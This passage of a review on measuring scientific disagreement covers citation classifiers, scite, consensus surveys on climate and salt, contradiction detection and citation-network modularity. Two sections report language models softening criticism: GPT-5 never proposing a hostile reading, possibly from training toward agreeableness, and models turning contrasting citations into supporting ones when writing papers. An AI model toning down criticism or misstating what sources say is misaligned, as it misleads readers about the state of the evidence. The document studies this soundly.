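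Hedging and disagreement also change differently as a paper ages. Hedging is usually highest soon after publication, although it can rise again when new questions arise. Lamers and colleagues found that disagreement peaked when the cited paper was five to nine years old, but kept rising with age in the physical sciences and mathematics. This makes sense if doubt about a new result comes before organised opposition to it, though the two studies used different corpora.

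Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of wording in about 71,000 sentences from medical papers on viruses. Half contained words for conflicting or contradictory findings and half did not. "May" appeared in 6.1% of the sentences about conflict and 3.2% of the others, but "could" was slightly less common in the sentences about conflict. "Inconclusive" was 42 times as common in the sentences about conflict as in the others. Common hedges are therefore poor indicators of conflicting findings, and some rarer words are much better ones.

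Chen and colleagues then counted the articles in 24 subject areas that contained at least one of the words "conflicting", "contradictory", "inconsistent", "discrepant" and "irreconcilable". The share was 32% in psychology, 13% in computer science, 7% in mathematics and 4% in chemistry. They called this a rate of uncertainty, but the words are closer in meaning to disagreement than to hedging.

These shares are far higher than the rates from the phrase method, partly because they are based on whole papers. When Lamers and colleagues counted papers, 3.5% had at least one flagged sentence. Chen and colleagues also accepted the five words anywhere in an article, including in a remark about inconsistent data within a single experiment, which helps explain the remaining gap. Counting papers also makes long ones more likely to qualify. Almost a quarter of the review articles in the Elsevier corpus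 contained a flagged sentence, so a field that publishes many reviews will appear to have more disagreement on this measure than one that publishes short reports.

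## Classifying citations with trained models and language models

A trained classifier learns from examples, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of wordings as a phrase search is. People first label thousands of citing sentences by hand according to the role of the citation, such as criticising the cited work, supporting it or acknowledging a method. A program learns which features of the wording go with each label and can then label millions of other sentences. Like a phrase search, it can't detect that two papers contradict each other if neither cites the other.

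### From labelled sentences to a label

Naive Bayes is one of the simplest classifiers. Suppose 2.4% of the hand-labelled sentences are critical, and "contrast" appears in 30% of the critical sentences but only 1% of the others. Before the program reads a new sentence, the odds that it is critical are 0.024/0.976, or about 0.025. "Contrast" is 30 times as common in critical sentences, so finding it multiplies the odds by 30, to 0.74, a probability of 42%. If the sentence also contains "reports", which appears in 20% of critical sentences and 5% of the others, the odds rise fourfold to 2.95, a probability of 75%. A program that labels everything above 50% as critical would need to find both words. The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent evidence, although "contrast" and "reports" often come from a single phrase, "in contrast to earlier reports".

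Later classifiers use language models such as SciBERT, which was trained on scientific papers. SciBERT turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it, so "contrast" gets different numbers in "in contrast to Smith" and "a contrast agent". An added layer converts these numbers into a probability for each label, and researchers fine-tune the whole model by adjusting it with the hand-labelled sentences. They can also skip this training and prompt a general-purpose model with written definitions of the labels. Simons, Zichert and Wüthrich (2025), in *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science*, found that fine-tuned models still dominated citation classification, with prompting as a lighter alternative.

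They also point out that results depend on how much surrounding text the program receives. An author might write, "Smith followed 400 coffee drinkers. Unfortunately, he did not ask whether they smoked." The criticism is in the second sentence, which contains no citation.

Researchers test a classifier on labelled sentences held back from training. They compare its labels with the human ones in an error table and use the table to calculate precision and recall for each label. Criticism is the hardest label to learn because examples are rare. When 2.4% of sentences are critical, hand-labelling 15,000 random sentences yields only about 360 critical ones.

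Developers have also changed the labels over the years. In 2006 Simone Teufel and colleagues sorted citations in computational linguistics into 12 categories, including one for weaknesses in the cited work and one for unfavourable comparisons. In 2018 David Jurgens and colleagues used six, with a single category for comparison and contrast. In 2019 Arman Cohan and colleagues released SciCite, a set of sentences labelled with three categories: background, method and comparison of results. Using fewer categories gives more examples of each, but SciCite's third category includes both results that agree and results that conflict, so even a program that reproduced its labels perfectly could not measure disagreement.

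One reason is that many developers had other purposes. Kunnath, Pride and colleagues (2021), in *A Meta-analysis of Semantic Classification of Citations*, describe research evaluation as a key application, because plain citation counts treat every citation equally. Simons and colleagues complain that such goals have shaped the labels, with little attention to how contested a citation's meaning can be.

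### Criticism in an immunology journal

Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl (2015), in *The incidence and role of negative citations in science*, used Naive Bayes to classify citations in 15,731 *Journal of Immunology* articles from 1998 to 2007. Researchers trained in immunology first labelled 15,000 citing sentences. They marked a citation as negative if it reported a failure to replicate earlier results, or a disagreement or inconsistency with earlier results, theory or literature. One of their examples begins "our findings differ from those of Yan and colleagues", which none of the 23 phrase queries would have matched.

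The program labelled 18,304 of the 762,355 citations as negative, or 2.4%. These negative citations went to 7.1% of the 146,891 cited papers and came from 31% of the citing articles.

About 84% of the negative citations were in the results and discussion sections, compared with 42% of other citations. Catalini and colleagues considered whether the program might be missing criticism of theories and methods because authors word it more subtly. They compared the vocabulary of negative citations across sections and found no systematic differences. But they compared only citations that the program had labelled negative, so the comparison can't show what the program missed.

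Criticised papers had more citations than papers that never received a negative one, and their first criticism tended to come within a few years of publication. Lamers and colleagues found that disagreement usually peaked later, when the cited paper was five to nine years old, but they measured the share of citing sentences that expressed disagreement at each age. A paper that is cited often in its first years has many chances to be criticised early, even if the share of critical citations is still low.

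After the first negative citation, a paper's citations fell markedly compared with those of all other papers. Much of this fall was due to the kind of paper that attracts criticism. Catalini and colleagues matched 7,741 of the 10,405 criticised papers with uncriticised papers of similar age and citation record. The two groups then received nearly the same number of citations, and the criticised papers fell slightly behind only after eight years or more.

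The team suggests that criticism may refine a finding without discrediting it, or that later authors may not notice the criticism. The average may also hide different outcomes, because the "negative" label covers both a failed replication and a minor discrepancy. For dating a settlement, then, a steady flow of citations is poor evidence that a paper has withstood criticism.

Negative citations were more likely to come from other immunologists, and from the authors' collaborators and their collaborators' collaborators, than from more distant researchers. They were less likely to come from people within 150 miles. The result for collaborators seems to conflict with Xia and colleagues' finding that neuroscientists are gentler with past co-authors. This may be because a collaborator who cites a paper five times has five chances to criticise it, even if each citation is less likely to be critical.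 The two teams also studied different fields and defined criticism differently.

### scite and the meaning of "contrasting"

The best-known classifier in everyday use is scite, a commercial citation index. When Nicholson, Mordaunt and colleagues (2021) described it, scite had analysed over 25 million articles and classified more than 880 million citation statements as supporting, contrasting or mentioning.

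The company defines "contrasting" narrowly. Rife, Nicholson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reply to Bakker et al* that the citing paper must offer evidence or a scientific argument against the cited claim. A sentence qualifies if it reports that, in contrast to several earlier studies, there was no difference in brain activity between two groups. But a sentence that calls Andrew Wakefield's paper on vaccines and autism "now-discredited" counts as "mentioning", because it presents no contrary evidence. By the same rule, a citation that merely called MacMahon and Yen's coffee study unreliable would not count as contrasting.

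This helps explain why the label is rare. According to scite's slide deck *Making Science Reliable* (2019), the database then held 2.3 million contradicting citations (later called "contrasting"), 13.3 million supporting and 293.3 million mentioning. Contradicting citations were 0.75% of the total.

Three librarians tested the labels independently. Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown (2023), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of scite, a Smart Citation Index*, looked up citations to retracted papers in systematic reviews. They found 98 that scite had classified, and compared its labels with their own. Their published totals and accuracy scores imply this error table:

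| Librarians' label | scite: supporting | scite: mentioning | scite: contrasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting (42) | 2 | 40 | 0 |
| Mentioning (39) | 0 | 39 | 0 |
| Contrasting (17) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

Recall for contrasting citations was zero. There were only 17 of them, so the true recall could be as high as about 20%, but that would also be poor.

Rife and colleagues, who all hold shares in scite's parent company, objected that the librarians had tested the program against a different definition. The librarians had labelled a citation as contrasting if the review treated the paper as retracted or raised concerns about it, and neither is enough under scite's definition. Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown (2025) replied in *Authors’ Reply to Rife et al* that they had tried to follow scite's published description, and that Rife and colleagues had misunderstood their labelling scheme. One of the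 passages Rife and colleagues gave as an example of the difference cites a paper that does not appear to have been retracted. For another, the librarians would have chosen the same label as scite.

The objection about definitions is still sound, so the test can't establish how accurate scite is by its own definitions. Citations to retracted papers are also an unusual sample. But the test does show that someone who relies on the contrasting label to find criticism in the ordinary sense could miss nearly all of it.

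### Close reading with GPT-5

A general-purpose language model can give the same label every time and still overlook a possible criticism. In *Scaling In, Not Up*, Simons (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on a footnote in Chubin and Moitra's 1975 article, which put the negative share of physics references at 5%. The footnote credits Derek Price with introducing a distinction between "references" and "citations", and adds that Gilbert and Woolgar then "reiterated" it. Gilbert and Woolgar had defined the two terms without crediting Price at that point, and in 1977 Gilbert suggested that the footnote, though it looks like routine attribution, could be an implied rebuke. He argued more broadly that competent readers may disagree about a reference's function, which would undermine any scheme for labelling references.

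In the first stage, GPT-5 received only the text of the footnote, Chubin and Moitra's own categories, and instructions to rely on the explicit wording. In all 30 runs it chose one of the two "supplementary" categories, never a negative one. In the second stage it also received the full texts of the citing and cited works, and had to propose five interpretations that went beyond the first label. Simons collected 450 interpretations from 90 runs and sorted them by theme. The most common, at 46%, was that Chubin and Moitra were allowing themselves to use the two terms loosely.

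In half of the runs, the prompt included instructions to work through the evidence in steps. Of these 45 outputs, 41 mentioned that Gilbert and Woolgar had not cited Price for the distinction, and all 45 identified the "introduced, then reiterated" wording as potentially loaded. Yet none of the 450 interpretations presented the footnote as a rebuke. Simons suggests that developers may have made the model less likely to propose hostile readings by training it to be agreeable.

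The prompt also affected the results. The step-by-step instructions made the "permission" reading 9 percentage points less common. Simons added a paragraph of examples to some prompts, and one version mentioned references that serve students more than peers. Eight interpretations described the footnote as a teaching aid, all from prompts with that paragraph.

The experiment used a single footnote with no agreed correct reading, and Simons did not vary the prompt for the first stage, so it doesn't show that simple labels are equally sensitive to the prompt. It does illustrate why repeating a classification is a weak check, since if a model misses veiled criticism in the same way each time, thirty identical answers will not reveal the error. Anyone comparing disagreement rates across years should at least keep the model and prompt fixed.

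A model's accuracy may change with the age of the text. Simons and colleagues warn that models trained mainly on recent writing may misrepresent older vocabulary and concepts. To check for this in a dispute that lasted fifty years, researchers would need hand-labelled sentences from each period.

### When models write the citations

Authors now use language models to write papers as well as to analyse them. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues described in the previous section, six models wrote replacements for the citing sentences in 1,746 papers on language technology. The models wrote contrasting citations less often than the human authors had (10.7% to 17.2% of the time, against 19%). The papers contained 63,944 citing sentences with 132,913 citations. For each replacement, a model received the neighbouring sentences, the section heading, the number of works to cite, and the paper's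 title, venue and year. Another model, Gemini-3-Flash, labelled the original and the replacement separately.

One of the papers had cited work showing that language models fail at a practical form of "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others believe. GPT-5.1 filled the gap with a sentence citing a different paper for the claim that models can show such abilities. Depending on the model, between 12.5% and 31.1% of contrasting sentences became supporting ones, while only 3.6% to 7.6% of supporting sentences became contrasting. The two labels were about equally common in the human text (21% supporting and 19% contrasting), so the imbalance isn't simply due to one being rarer.

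Three people checked the judge's labels on 90 of the original sentences. The judge matched their majority verdict 73% of the time, with a kappa of 0.60. A second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, matched it 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.39. For contrasting citations, the first judge had a precision of 67% and a recall of 80%.

That recall figure is probably too optimistic for the whole corpus. The sample had 30 sentences for each of the three labels. The reported scores imply that the annotators accepted 20 of the judge's 30 contrasting labels and found five more contrasting sentences under the other two labels. "Mentioning" sentences make up 60% of the corpus but only a third of the sample, so the sample underweights contrasting sentences that the judge labelled as mentioning. If the judge had labelled all five missed sentences as mentioning, the true contrasting share would be about 23% and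 the judge's recall about 55%. If it had labelled all five as supporting, the share would be about 16%. This range is rough because the sample is so small.

The same annotators also labelled GPT-5.1's replacements for 77 of the sentences. By majority vote, they labelled 26% of the originals and 18% of the replacements as contrasting. The first automatic judge labelled 35% of the originals and 19% of the replacements as contrasting, and the second labelled 27% and 9%. The replacements are therefore less critical by both the human and the automatic labels, but the drop is about twice as large in the automatic ones.

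If authors leave such sentences in their papers, measured disagreement would fall, perhaps unevenly across sections. Human authors wrote contrasting citations in discussion sections at 1.16 times their average rate across sections, while the models wrote them there at only 0.49 to 0.89 times their own average. A fall concentrated in discussion sections would therefore be a reason to suspect that writing tools caused it.

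The works that appear to be criticized could change too. When the models wrote a contrasting citation, they chose works on average 1.6 to 3.3 years older than those human authors chose. This could make old disputes look more active than they are and new ones less active.

The experiment doesn't show that any of this has happened in published papers, where authors can tell a model what to criticise. Liu and colleagues didn't ask other people to fill the gaps either, and a person guessing the missing sentence might also choose something blander than the original.

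When the team gave GPT-5.1 the whole paragraph and the paper's abstract for 600 of the gaps, the contrasting share rose only from 10.0% to 10.9%, which counts against this explanation. But an abstract may not reveal what the author thought of a particular study. The human baseline is also uncertain, because the original papers date from 2025 and some of their authors may have used language models.

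### Why the rates range from 0.3% to 19%

The phrase method, the immunology classifier and the language-model judge gave very different rates of criticism:

| Method | Literature | What counts | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase search | Elsevier journals, all fields | One of 23 word patterns | Share of citing sentences | 0.31% |
| Naive Bayes | One immunology journal | Failed replication, disagreement or inconsistency | Share of citations | 2.4% |
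| Language-model judge | Three language technology conferences | Contradiction or disagreement, but also competing approaches and baselines | Average share per paper | 19% |

Differences between fields do not explain most of the gap. The phrase method's rate for biomedical and health sciences was 0.41%, about a sixth of the rate in immunology. Its rate for mathematics and computer science was 0.06%, roughly 1/300 of the rate in the language technology papers, so comparing similar fields widens that gap. Catalini and colleagues also checked 2,860 citations in mathematics papers by hand and judged 1.7% of them negative, far above the phrase method's 0.06%.

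The phrase method finds less partly by design, since Lamers and colleagues accepted lower recall to avoid false alarms. The difference between the other two methods probably comes mostly from how they define disagreement. For example, the judge labelled as contrasting a sentence that describes a group of text-compression methods as more efficient than the alternatives. The next sentence says that current versions assess each sentence or document in isolation, a limitation the new method is meant to overcome. Papers on language technology routinely introduce a method with comparisons like this, and the immunologists' definition would probably exclude most of them. If only one in eight of the judge's contrasting citations involved a real dispute, the rate would be about the same as in immunology.

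Counting citations instead of sentences can also change the rate of criticism considerably. Suppose a paper has 100 citing sentences. One reads "Our results contradict five earlier studies" and cites all five, and the other 99 each cite one work without criticizing it. Then 1% of the sentences are critical, but 5 of the 104 citations (4.8%) are.

Averaging over papers gives short papers more weight. If one paper has two critical sentences out of ten and another has two out of ninety, the average of their rates is 11%, but the rate for all 100 sentences is 4%. The immunology rate could likewise be reported as 2.4%, 7.1% or 31%, depending on whether one counts citations, cited papers or citing papers. The difference between 2.4% and 19% is therefore not evidence that language researchers disagree more than immunologists. Comparing the two fields would require using the same definition and unit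 for both, and checking the labels by hand in each.

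## Counting which side each paper takes

To count the papers on each side of a dispute, researchers code each paper's stance on the disputed question (for, against, mixed or none) and track the shares over time. Unlike a citation-role classifier, which labels how one paper treats another, stance coding also works on papers that cite none of their opponents.

The best-known use of the method concerns whether humans are causing global warming. Surveys in 2004, 2013 and 2021 all found that very few papers deny it. The surveys still led to a long dispute, mostly about how to treat papers that take no position.

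### How the climate surveys coded papers

The historian of science Naomi Oreskes published the first of the three studies, which covered 928 abstracts from 1993 to 2003. None of the abstracts rejected human-caused warming. She counted 75% as endorsing it, because she assumed anyone studying the impacts of climate change or ways to limit it accepted the cause.

Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*, used a larger corpus and stricter rules. They searched Web of Science for articles from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change" and kept 11,944 abstracts. Volunteers from the climate website Skeptical Science rated each one on a seven-level scale:

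- Levels 1 to 3 are endorsements. At level 1 the abstract presents humans as the main cause, at level 2 it presents them as a cause without giving their share, and at level 3 it only implies this, for example by recommending that soils store carbon to limit climate change.
- Level 4 covers abstracts that don't mention the cause, and those that call it uncertain.
- Levels 5 to 7 are rejections, from implied ones (such as proposing a natural cause for most of the warming) to explicit claims that humans cause less than half of it.

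Two people rated each abstract independently, without seeing its authors, journal or date. They disagreed about the level of endorsement 33% of the time. They could then compare reasons anonymously and change their ratings, which reduced disagreement to 16%, and a third person decided the remaining cases. The 33% figure better indicates how reliably strangers could apply the rules, because the later ratings were no longer independent.

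The final count was 3,896 endorsements, 78 rejections, 40 uncertain abstracts and 7,930 abstracts with no position. Endorsements made up 97.1% of the 4,014 abstracts that took a position, counting "uncertain" as a position.

Cook and colleagues also re-rated the papers that matched Oreskes's search. Under their rules, only 28% of 894 abstracts endorsed human-caused warming and 72% took no position. *Beyond counting climate consensus*, by Pearce, Grundmann and colleagues, cites the gap between this result and Oreskes's as evidence that such counts invite new arguments about the judgements behind them. The gap shows how much the number of endorsements depends on the coding rules. The number of rejections was less sensitive to the rules, since both teams found none.

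Richard Tol used data from Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues to estimate a slightly lower consensus on anthropogenic global warming than they had. In *Reply to 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* (2014), they answered that a calculation error had created about 300 rejections that did not exist, and they put the consensus at 97%, give or take one point. Corrections for rating errors are risky here because the rejection group is so small that moving 1% of the no-position abstracts into it would double its size. In *Comment on 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* (2016), Tol complained that the team had not tested for systematic differences between raters or explained how it kept them independent.

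Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, extended the survey to 2020. Their search also included "climate change" without "global" and returned 88,125 papers. They drew 3,000 at random and excluded 282, such as studies of public opinion, that were not about climate science itself. Of the remaining 2,718, four rejected human-caused warming. Lynas did all the ratings himself, so nobody can calculate how often a second coder would have agreed.

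The team also searched for sceptical papers directly. Software identified words that were more common in the sceptical papers of the 2013 survey, such as "cosmic" and "rays", and used them to rank all 88,125 papers. Lynas read the top 1,000 and found 28 sceptical ones, 16 of them in the first 100. But only one of the four sceptical papers in the random sample was among the 28, which suggests that the search found roughly a quarter of the sceptical papers. Scaling up the random sample gives about 118 sceptical papers in the whole corpus, and 28 is about a quarter of that too. Both estimates rest on only four papers, so they are very rough.

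### The dispute over the denominator

The same ratings give very different percentages, depending on which papers go into the denominator:

| Measure | Cook and colleagues, 1991–2011 | Lynas and colleagues, 2012–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsements, as a share of papers that take a position | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Papers that do not reject the claim, as a share of all papers | 99.3% | 99.85% |
| Endorsements, as a share of all papers | 33% | 31% |
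| Endorsements, among abstracts that say whether humans cause more or less than half the warming | 87% | 95% |

The teams' headline figures come from different rows, so comparing 97.1% with 99.85% exaggerates how much the literature changed. The share of rejections did fall, though, from about 0.65% of papers to 0.15%.

James Powell argued for the second row. According to Lynas and colleagues, he pointed out that experts on plate tectonics or evolution rarely restate the theory, so a count of endorsements would find no consensus in those fields. Lynas and colleagues report both measures but prefer Powell's. They think a researcher who doubted human-caused warming would be very unlikely to publish study after study of its impacts without ever raising the question of cause. They also consider a stated rejection easier to identify objectively than an implied endorsement.

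Andy Skuce, who co-wrote the 2013 survey, summarised his team's reply on Skeptical Science. He called Powell's method circular because it assumes near-universal agreement to classify silence as agreement. It can also miss implied rejections, which were more common than explicit ones. He accepted that most researchers whose abstracts took no position probably agree that humans are causing the warming, but not that all of them do.

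Skuce and his co-authors also tried their own method on plate tectonics. They read 331 abstracts from two geology journals in 2015 and counted uncritical mentions of processes such as sea-floor spreading as implied endorsements. They found 95 endorsements, no rejections and 236 abstracts with no position. The method therefore gives a consensus of 100% if implied endorsements count. But only 29% of the abstracts endorsed the theory, so the third row of the table can be misleading for a settled question.

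Powell's measure treats silence as assent, so it fails in a different situation, when the silent authors would have had no reason to object. Climate researchers arguably would have had a reason, but researchers writing about how to brew coffee would have no reason to dispute a claim about cancer. Suppose a search on coffee returns 1,000 papers, of which 980 are about brewing, 10 conclude that coffee causes cancer and 10 conclude that it doesn't. Only 1% of the papers reject each claim, so the measure gives a 99% consensus that coffee causes cancer and a 99% consensus that it doesn't, even though the papers that take a position are evenly split.

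Whether papers with no position are counted also affects trends. In the 2013 survey, the share of abstracts with no position grew by about 0.9 percentage points a year. Endorsements therefore fell as a share of all papers, which would suggest that support was declining. Among papers that took a position, however, endorsements rose by about 0.1 points a year, to roughly 98% in 2011. Cook and colleagues attribute the growth in abstracts with no position to acceptance, since scientists tend to write about what is still unresolved.

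Critics also disputed which claim a paper had to endorse to count toward the consensus. *Climate Consensus and 'Misinformation'* (Legates, Soon and colleagues, 2015) counted only papers endorsing the claim that humans caused most of the warming since 1950, and found that they made up 0.3% of the 2013 corpus. This combines the strictest definition of endorsement with the broadest denominator. Skeptical Science replied that only 75 abstracts addressed the size of the human contribution, and that 65 of them (87%) attributed most of the warming to humans. This comparison is fairer, but the sample is small. The 97% figure supports a weaker claim than many readers assume, because most of the endorsements do not specify how much of the warming humans caused.

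### Dissent that abstracts leave out

Abstracts are quick to read, but authors may leave an unpopular conclusion out of them. *Ninety-Nine Percent?* (2023), a critique of the survey by Lynas and colleagues, tested this on 50 papers that rejected human-caused warming or its predominance. The critics chose papers with known sceptical conclusions or by known sceptics, and read each in full to confirm its position. When they rated the abstracts alone, 54% looked neutral or supportive. The critics suggest that authors tone down their abstracts to avoid antagonising referees.

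However, this has little effect on the overall result. If only 46% of rejections can be detected from abstracts, the four that Lynas found imply a total of about nine, and the share of papers that do not reject the claim would fall from 99.85% to 99.7%. This correction is only approximate because the 50 papers are not a random sample, but the share would fall below 99% only if far more rejections than this were undetectable from abstracts.

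The critics also argued that the data support only a range, from 32% if every neutral paper counts against the consensus to 99.8% if they all count for it. (The lower figure should be 31%, because their 892 endorsements include 47 papers that Lynas had excluded.) They acknowledged that these are theoretical limits. Their two raters agreed poorly, giving the same score to only 42% of the 50 abstracts, with a kappa of 0.19, but the critics had deliberately chosen papers whose abstracts might be hard to classify.

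A better check is to ask the authors. Cook and colleagues emailed 8,547 of them, and 1,200 replied (14%), rating 2,142 of their own papers from the full text:

| Stance | From the abstract | According to the author |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses | 791 | 1,342 |
| No position or undecided | 1,339 | 761 |
| Rejects | 12 | 39 |

The team emphasised that 97.2% of the self-rated papers with a position endorsed the consensus, almost the same as for the full set of abstracts. But among the abstracts of the self-rated papers, 791 of the 803 that took a position endorsed the consensus, or 98.5%. Authors rating their own papers reported over three times as many rejections as the abstract raters found, but only 1.7 times as many endorsements. Dissent seems to be left out of abstracts more often than agreement, as the critics suspected, though here this changed the result by little more than one percentage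 point.

### Combining stance with citations: the salt dispute

Climate papers are so one-sided that they show little about how opposing camps treat each other. The literature on dietary salt is more evenly divided. *Why do we think we know what we know?* (Trinquart, Johns and Galea, 2016) collected 269 reports from 1978 to 2014 on whether eating less salt prevents heart disease, strokes or early death across a population. Two of the authors coded each report, mainly from the conclusion in its abstract. They judged 54% supportive, 33% contradictory and 13% inconclusive.

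The majority depends on the type of report:

| Type of report | Supportive | Contradictory | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary studies | 27 | 34 | 7 |
| Systematic reviews | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Guidelines | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Comments, letters and other reviews | 106 | 51 | 19 |

Among reports of new data, contradictory papers were more common than supportive ones. The overall supportive majority came from guidelines and commentary, which made up most of the corpus. A stance count should therefore separate types of paper, or a few people who write many letters could outweigh the studies they discuss.

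Trinquart and colleagues then examined citations between pairs of reports, using a statistical model that adjusted for the type of the cited report, the years of publication and the prominence of the journals. The odds that one report cited another were 1.51 times as high if both had reached the same conclusion. The corresponding ratio of probabilities is smaller. For example, if a report had a 15% chance of citing one with a different conclusion, its chance of citing one with the same conclusion would be 21%, or 1.4 times as high.

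This is a clear preference, but it falls well short of the two "silos" the team describes. Some of it may come from authors citing themselves and their collaborators. The team also did not separate favourable citations from critical ones.

Co-authorship was more divided. About five in six co-author links joined people the team had placed on the same side. This result comes partly from the method, because the team inferred people's positions from their reports, and co-authors share reports.

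The clearest sign of trouble was that systematic reviews on the two sides drew conclusions from different evidence, which stance counts alone would not have revealed. Ten reviews covered 48 primary studies, but a study included in one review had only a 27% chance of being included in another. On average, supportive reviews included 44% of the supportive studies, while the other reviews included 23%. Contradictory reviews favoured contradictory studies in the same way.

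### Comparing claims automatically

Stance coding requires someone to choose the question in advance. Software can also look for conflicts that nobody has listed, including conflicts between papers that never cite each other. It usually works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts claims from each paper, ideally with the population, method and outcome attached.
2. A search retrieves claims about similar matters. A thousand papers with five claims each would give about 12.5 million possible pairs, but checking only the 20 most similar claims for each one leaves at most 100,000.
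3. A model judges whether the two claims in each pair can both be true.
4. People check the pairs that the model flags.

Human checking is necessary because real contradictions are rare. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 pairs are contradictory, and the model detects 90% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will return 450 real contradictions and 995 false alarms, a precision of 31%. The model also cannot detect any contradiction that the search in step 2 failed to retrieve.

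Much of the work on judging contradictions uses peer reviews, where two experts assess the same manuscript. A 2023 system, ContraSciView, compared isolated pairs of sentences and labelled each pair as contradictory or not. Kumar, Kamdar and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Disagree*, built a successor that reads both reviews in full. One model extracts possible conflicts on each aspect of the manuscript, such as its novelty or clarity. Two others independently score each conflict from 0 (not a real contradiction) to 3. If their scores differ, each model argues for its original score for a fixed number of rounds, and a further model chooses between the two scores. The system doesn't let the debating models change their scores because language models tend to adopt each other's positions too easily in a debate.

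To test the system, Kumar and colleagues had experts label 800 pairs of reviews that an older model, GPT-4o mini, had flagged as potentially contradictory. The experts found at least one contradiction in 352 of them, so more than half of the flags appear to have been false alarms. The benchmark can't show how many contradictions GPT-4o mini missed, because the experts labeled only pairs it had flagged. On this test, the new system identified conflicting passages and matched the experts' scores better than single models did.

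Comparing papers is harder than comparing reviews of the same manuscript, because two papers may appear to conflict when they are about different things. Of the 48 salt studies in the systematic reviews, 35% were in the general population and 17% in people with heart failure. About half followed groups of people over time, and about a quarter were randomised trials. Some measured deaths from any cause, and others measured strokes. If one study found that less salt helped healthy adults and another found that it harmed heart patients, both could be right.

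Statistical wording also produces false contradictions. A large study might find a 30% higher risk of cancer among coffee drinkers, with a 95% interval from 5% to 61% higher, while a smaller study finds a 25% higher risk, with an interval from 20% lower to 95% higher. The estimates are almost the same, but the first abstract reports "an association" and the second "no significant association", so a program comparing the sentences would probably flag a contradiction. Extracting the numbers along with the claims would prevent this mistake, and checkers should look at the populations, doses and outcomes before they record a disagreement.

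### Why papers are not votes

Counting papers can give a different result from counting scientists, because some people publish far more than others and papers have different numbers of authors. In the salt literature, a quarter of the authors on the contradictory side produced three-quarters of its reports. In the 2013 climate survey, endorsing abstracts had 3.4 authors on average and rejecting ones had 2.0, so counting authors instead of papers raised the consensus from 97.1% to 98.4%. Neither figure shows what all those people privately believed, since a co-author may have contributed only a measurement, and finding that out requires surveying them.

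A count also does not measure the weight of the evidence. Suppose coffee slightly raises the risk of some cancer, but each study is so small that it has only a 30% chance of detecting the effect. About 70 of every 100 studies will report no link, and more studies of the same size will only make the wrong answer look better established. Combining the data from all 100 could reveal the effect.

Studies also differ in quality. Neal (2016), in *The salt wars described but not explained*, objected that Trinquart and colleagues had not assessed the quality of the research that authors cited most. Without such an assessment, he argued, a polarised literature need not mean that the evidence is uncertain. Neal chairs the Australian division of World Action on Salt and Health and thinks the evidence favours eating less salt, but his objection would apply equally if the evidence favoured the other side.

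Ioannidis (2016), in *Salt and the assault of opinion on evidence*, doubted that the published record is a fair sample of the evidence, because researchers, reviewers and editors influence which results appear and how authors interpret them. He cited 185 meta-analyses (studies that combine earlier results) of antidepressants published over seven years, 79% of which had industry involvement. Only one of the 55 with authors from industry expressed reservations about the drugs, compared with half of those without industry involvement.

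## Finding opposed camps from who cites whom

A person or a program has to read every paper to count stances. Looking for camps in citation networks takes less work, because databases already list which papers cite which. If each side of a dispute builds mainly on its own work, the two sides should form separate communities in the network, and the division should fade as they come to agree. Sociologists disagree about whether citations can show this.

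### Calculating modularity

Modularity compares the share of links inside communities with the share that chance would put there:

Q = Σ [ L/m − (d/2m)² ]

Here Q is the modularity, and Σ means adding up the expression in brackets for every community. The other symbols are:

- m, the number of links in the whole network
- L, the number of links with both ends inside the community
- d, the number of link ends inside the community, which is the total of its papers' links

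The first term, L/m, is the share of all links inside the community. Every link has two ends, so the network has 2m ends, and a fraction d/2m of them belong to the community. If the ends were paired at random, the chance that both ends of a link belonged to the community would be about (d/2m)².

For example, a network might have two groups of four papers on coffee and cancer. Every paper is linked to every other in its group, which makes six links per group, and one more link joins the groups. The total number of links, m, is then 13. Each group has six internal links (L = 6) and 13 link ends (d = 13), twelve from the internal links and one from the link between groups. Each group contributes 6/13 − (13/26)², or about 0.21, so modularity is about 0.42.

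If the next citation window also has two groups of four papers with six links inside each, but eight links between them, then m and d are both 20. With the same division, each group contributes 6/20 − (20/40)² = 0.05, so modularity is 0.10.

Modularity falls from 0.42 to 0.10 whether the eight cross-links are friendly or hostile, because the formula doesn't account for what the citing author wrote. If they are friendly, the groups have begun to use each other's work and the fall could reasonably indicate growing consensus, but if all eight are attacks, the quarrel has grown.

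A signed network, whose links are marked as supportive or critical, can distinguish these cases. One signed version of modularity calculates Q separately for supportive and critical links, weights each value by that type's share of all links, and subtracts the critical value from the supportive one. With eight attacks, every supportive link is inside a group (Q = 0.50) and every critical link is between groups (Q = −0.50). The signed score is (12/20 × 0.50) − (8/20 × −0.50) = 0.50, while eight friendly cross-links would give 0.10. But a single attack would also give 0.50. The score measures how consistently support falls within groups and criticism between them, so researchers have to count the attacks separately to learn how much the groups criticize each other.

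In a real network nobody knows the groups in advance, so a program looks for the division with the highest modularity. It can't try them all. Eight papers can form groups in 4,140 ways, and twenty papers in about 52 trillion. A popular shortcut, the Louvain method, works as follows:

1. It starts with every paper in a community of its own.
2. It takes the papers one at a time and moves each into whichever neighbouring community raises modularity most, until no move helps.
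3. It then treats each community as a single point and repeats the process, so that whole communities can merge.

The result can depend on the order in which the program processes the papers, so two runs on the same network may give different communities.

### Consensus as a fall in modularity

In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, Shwed and Bearman used modularity to test whether scientists had reached a consensus. They wanted a procedure that required no expert judgement. One reason, according to the project's grant record on Grantome, a website that collects research grants, is that experts who call a question settled may be accused of promoting a political agenda.

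The procedure adams and Light describe begins with a keyword search. The researchers then build a citation network for each of a series of overlapping time windows, each starting a little later than the last. They calculate each network's modularity and scale it by the logarithm of the number of papers, since modularity depends on network size. They treat high modularity as a sign of rivalry, and a lasting fall to a low level as consensus.

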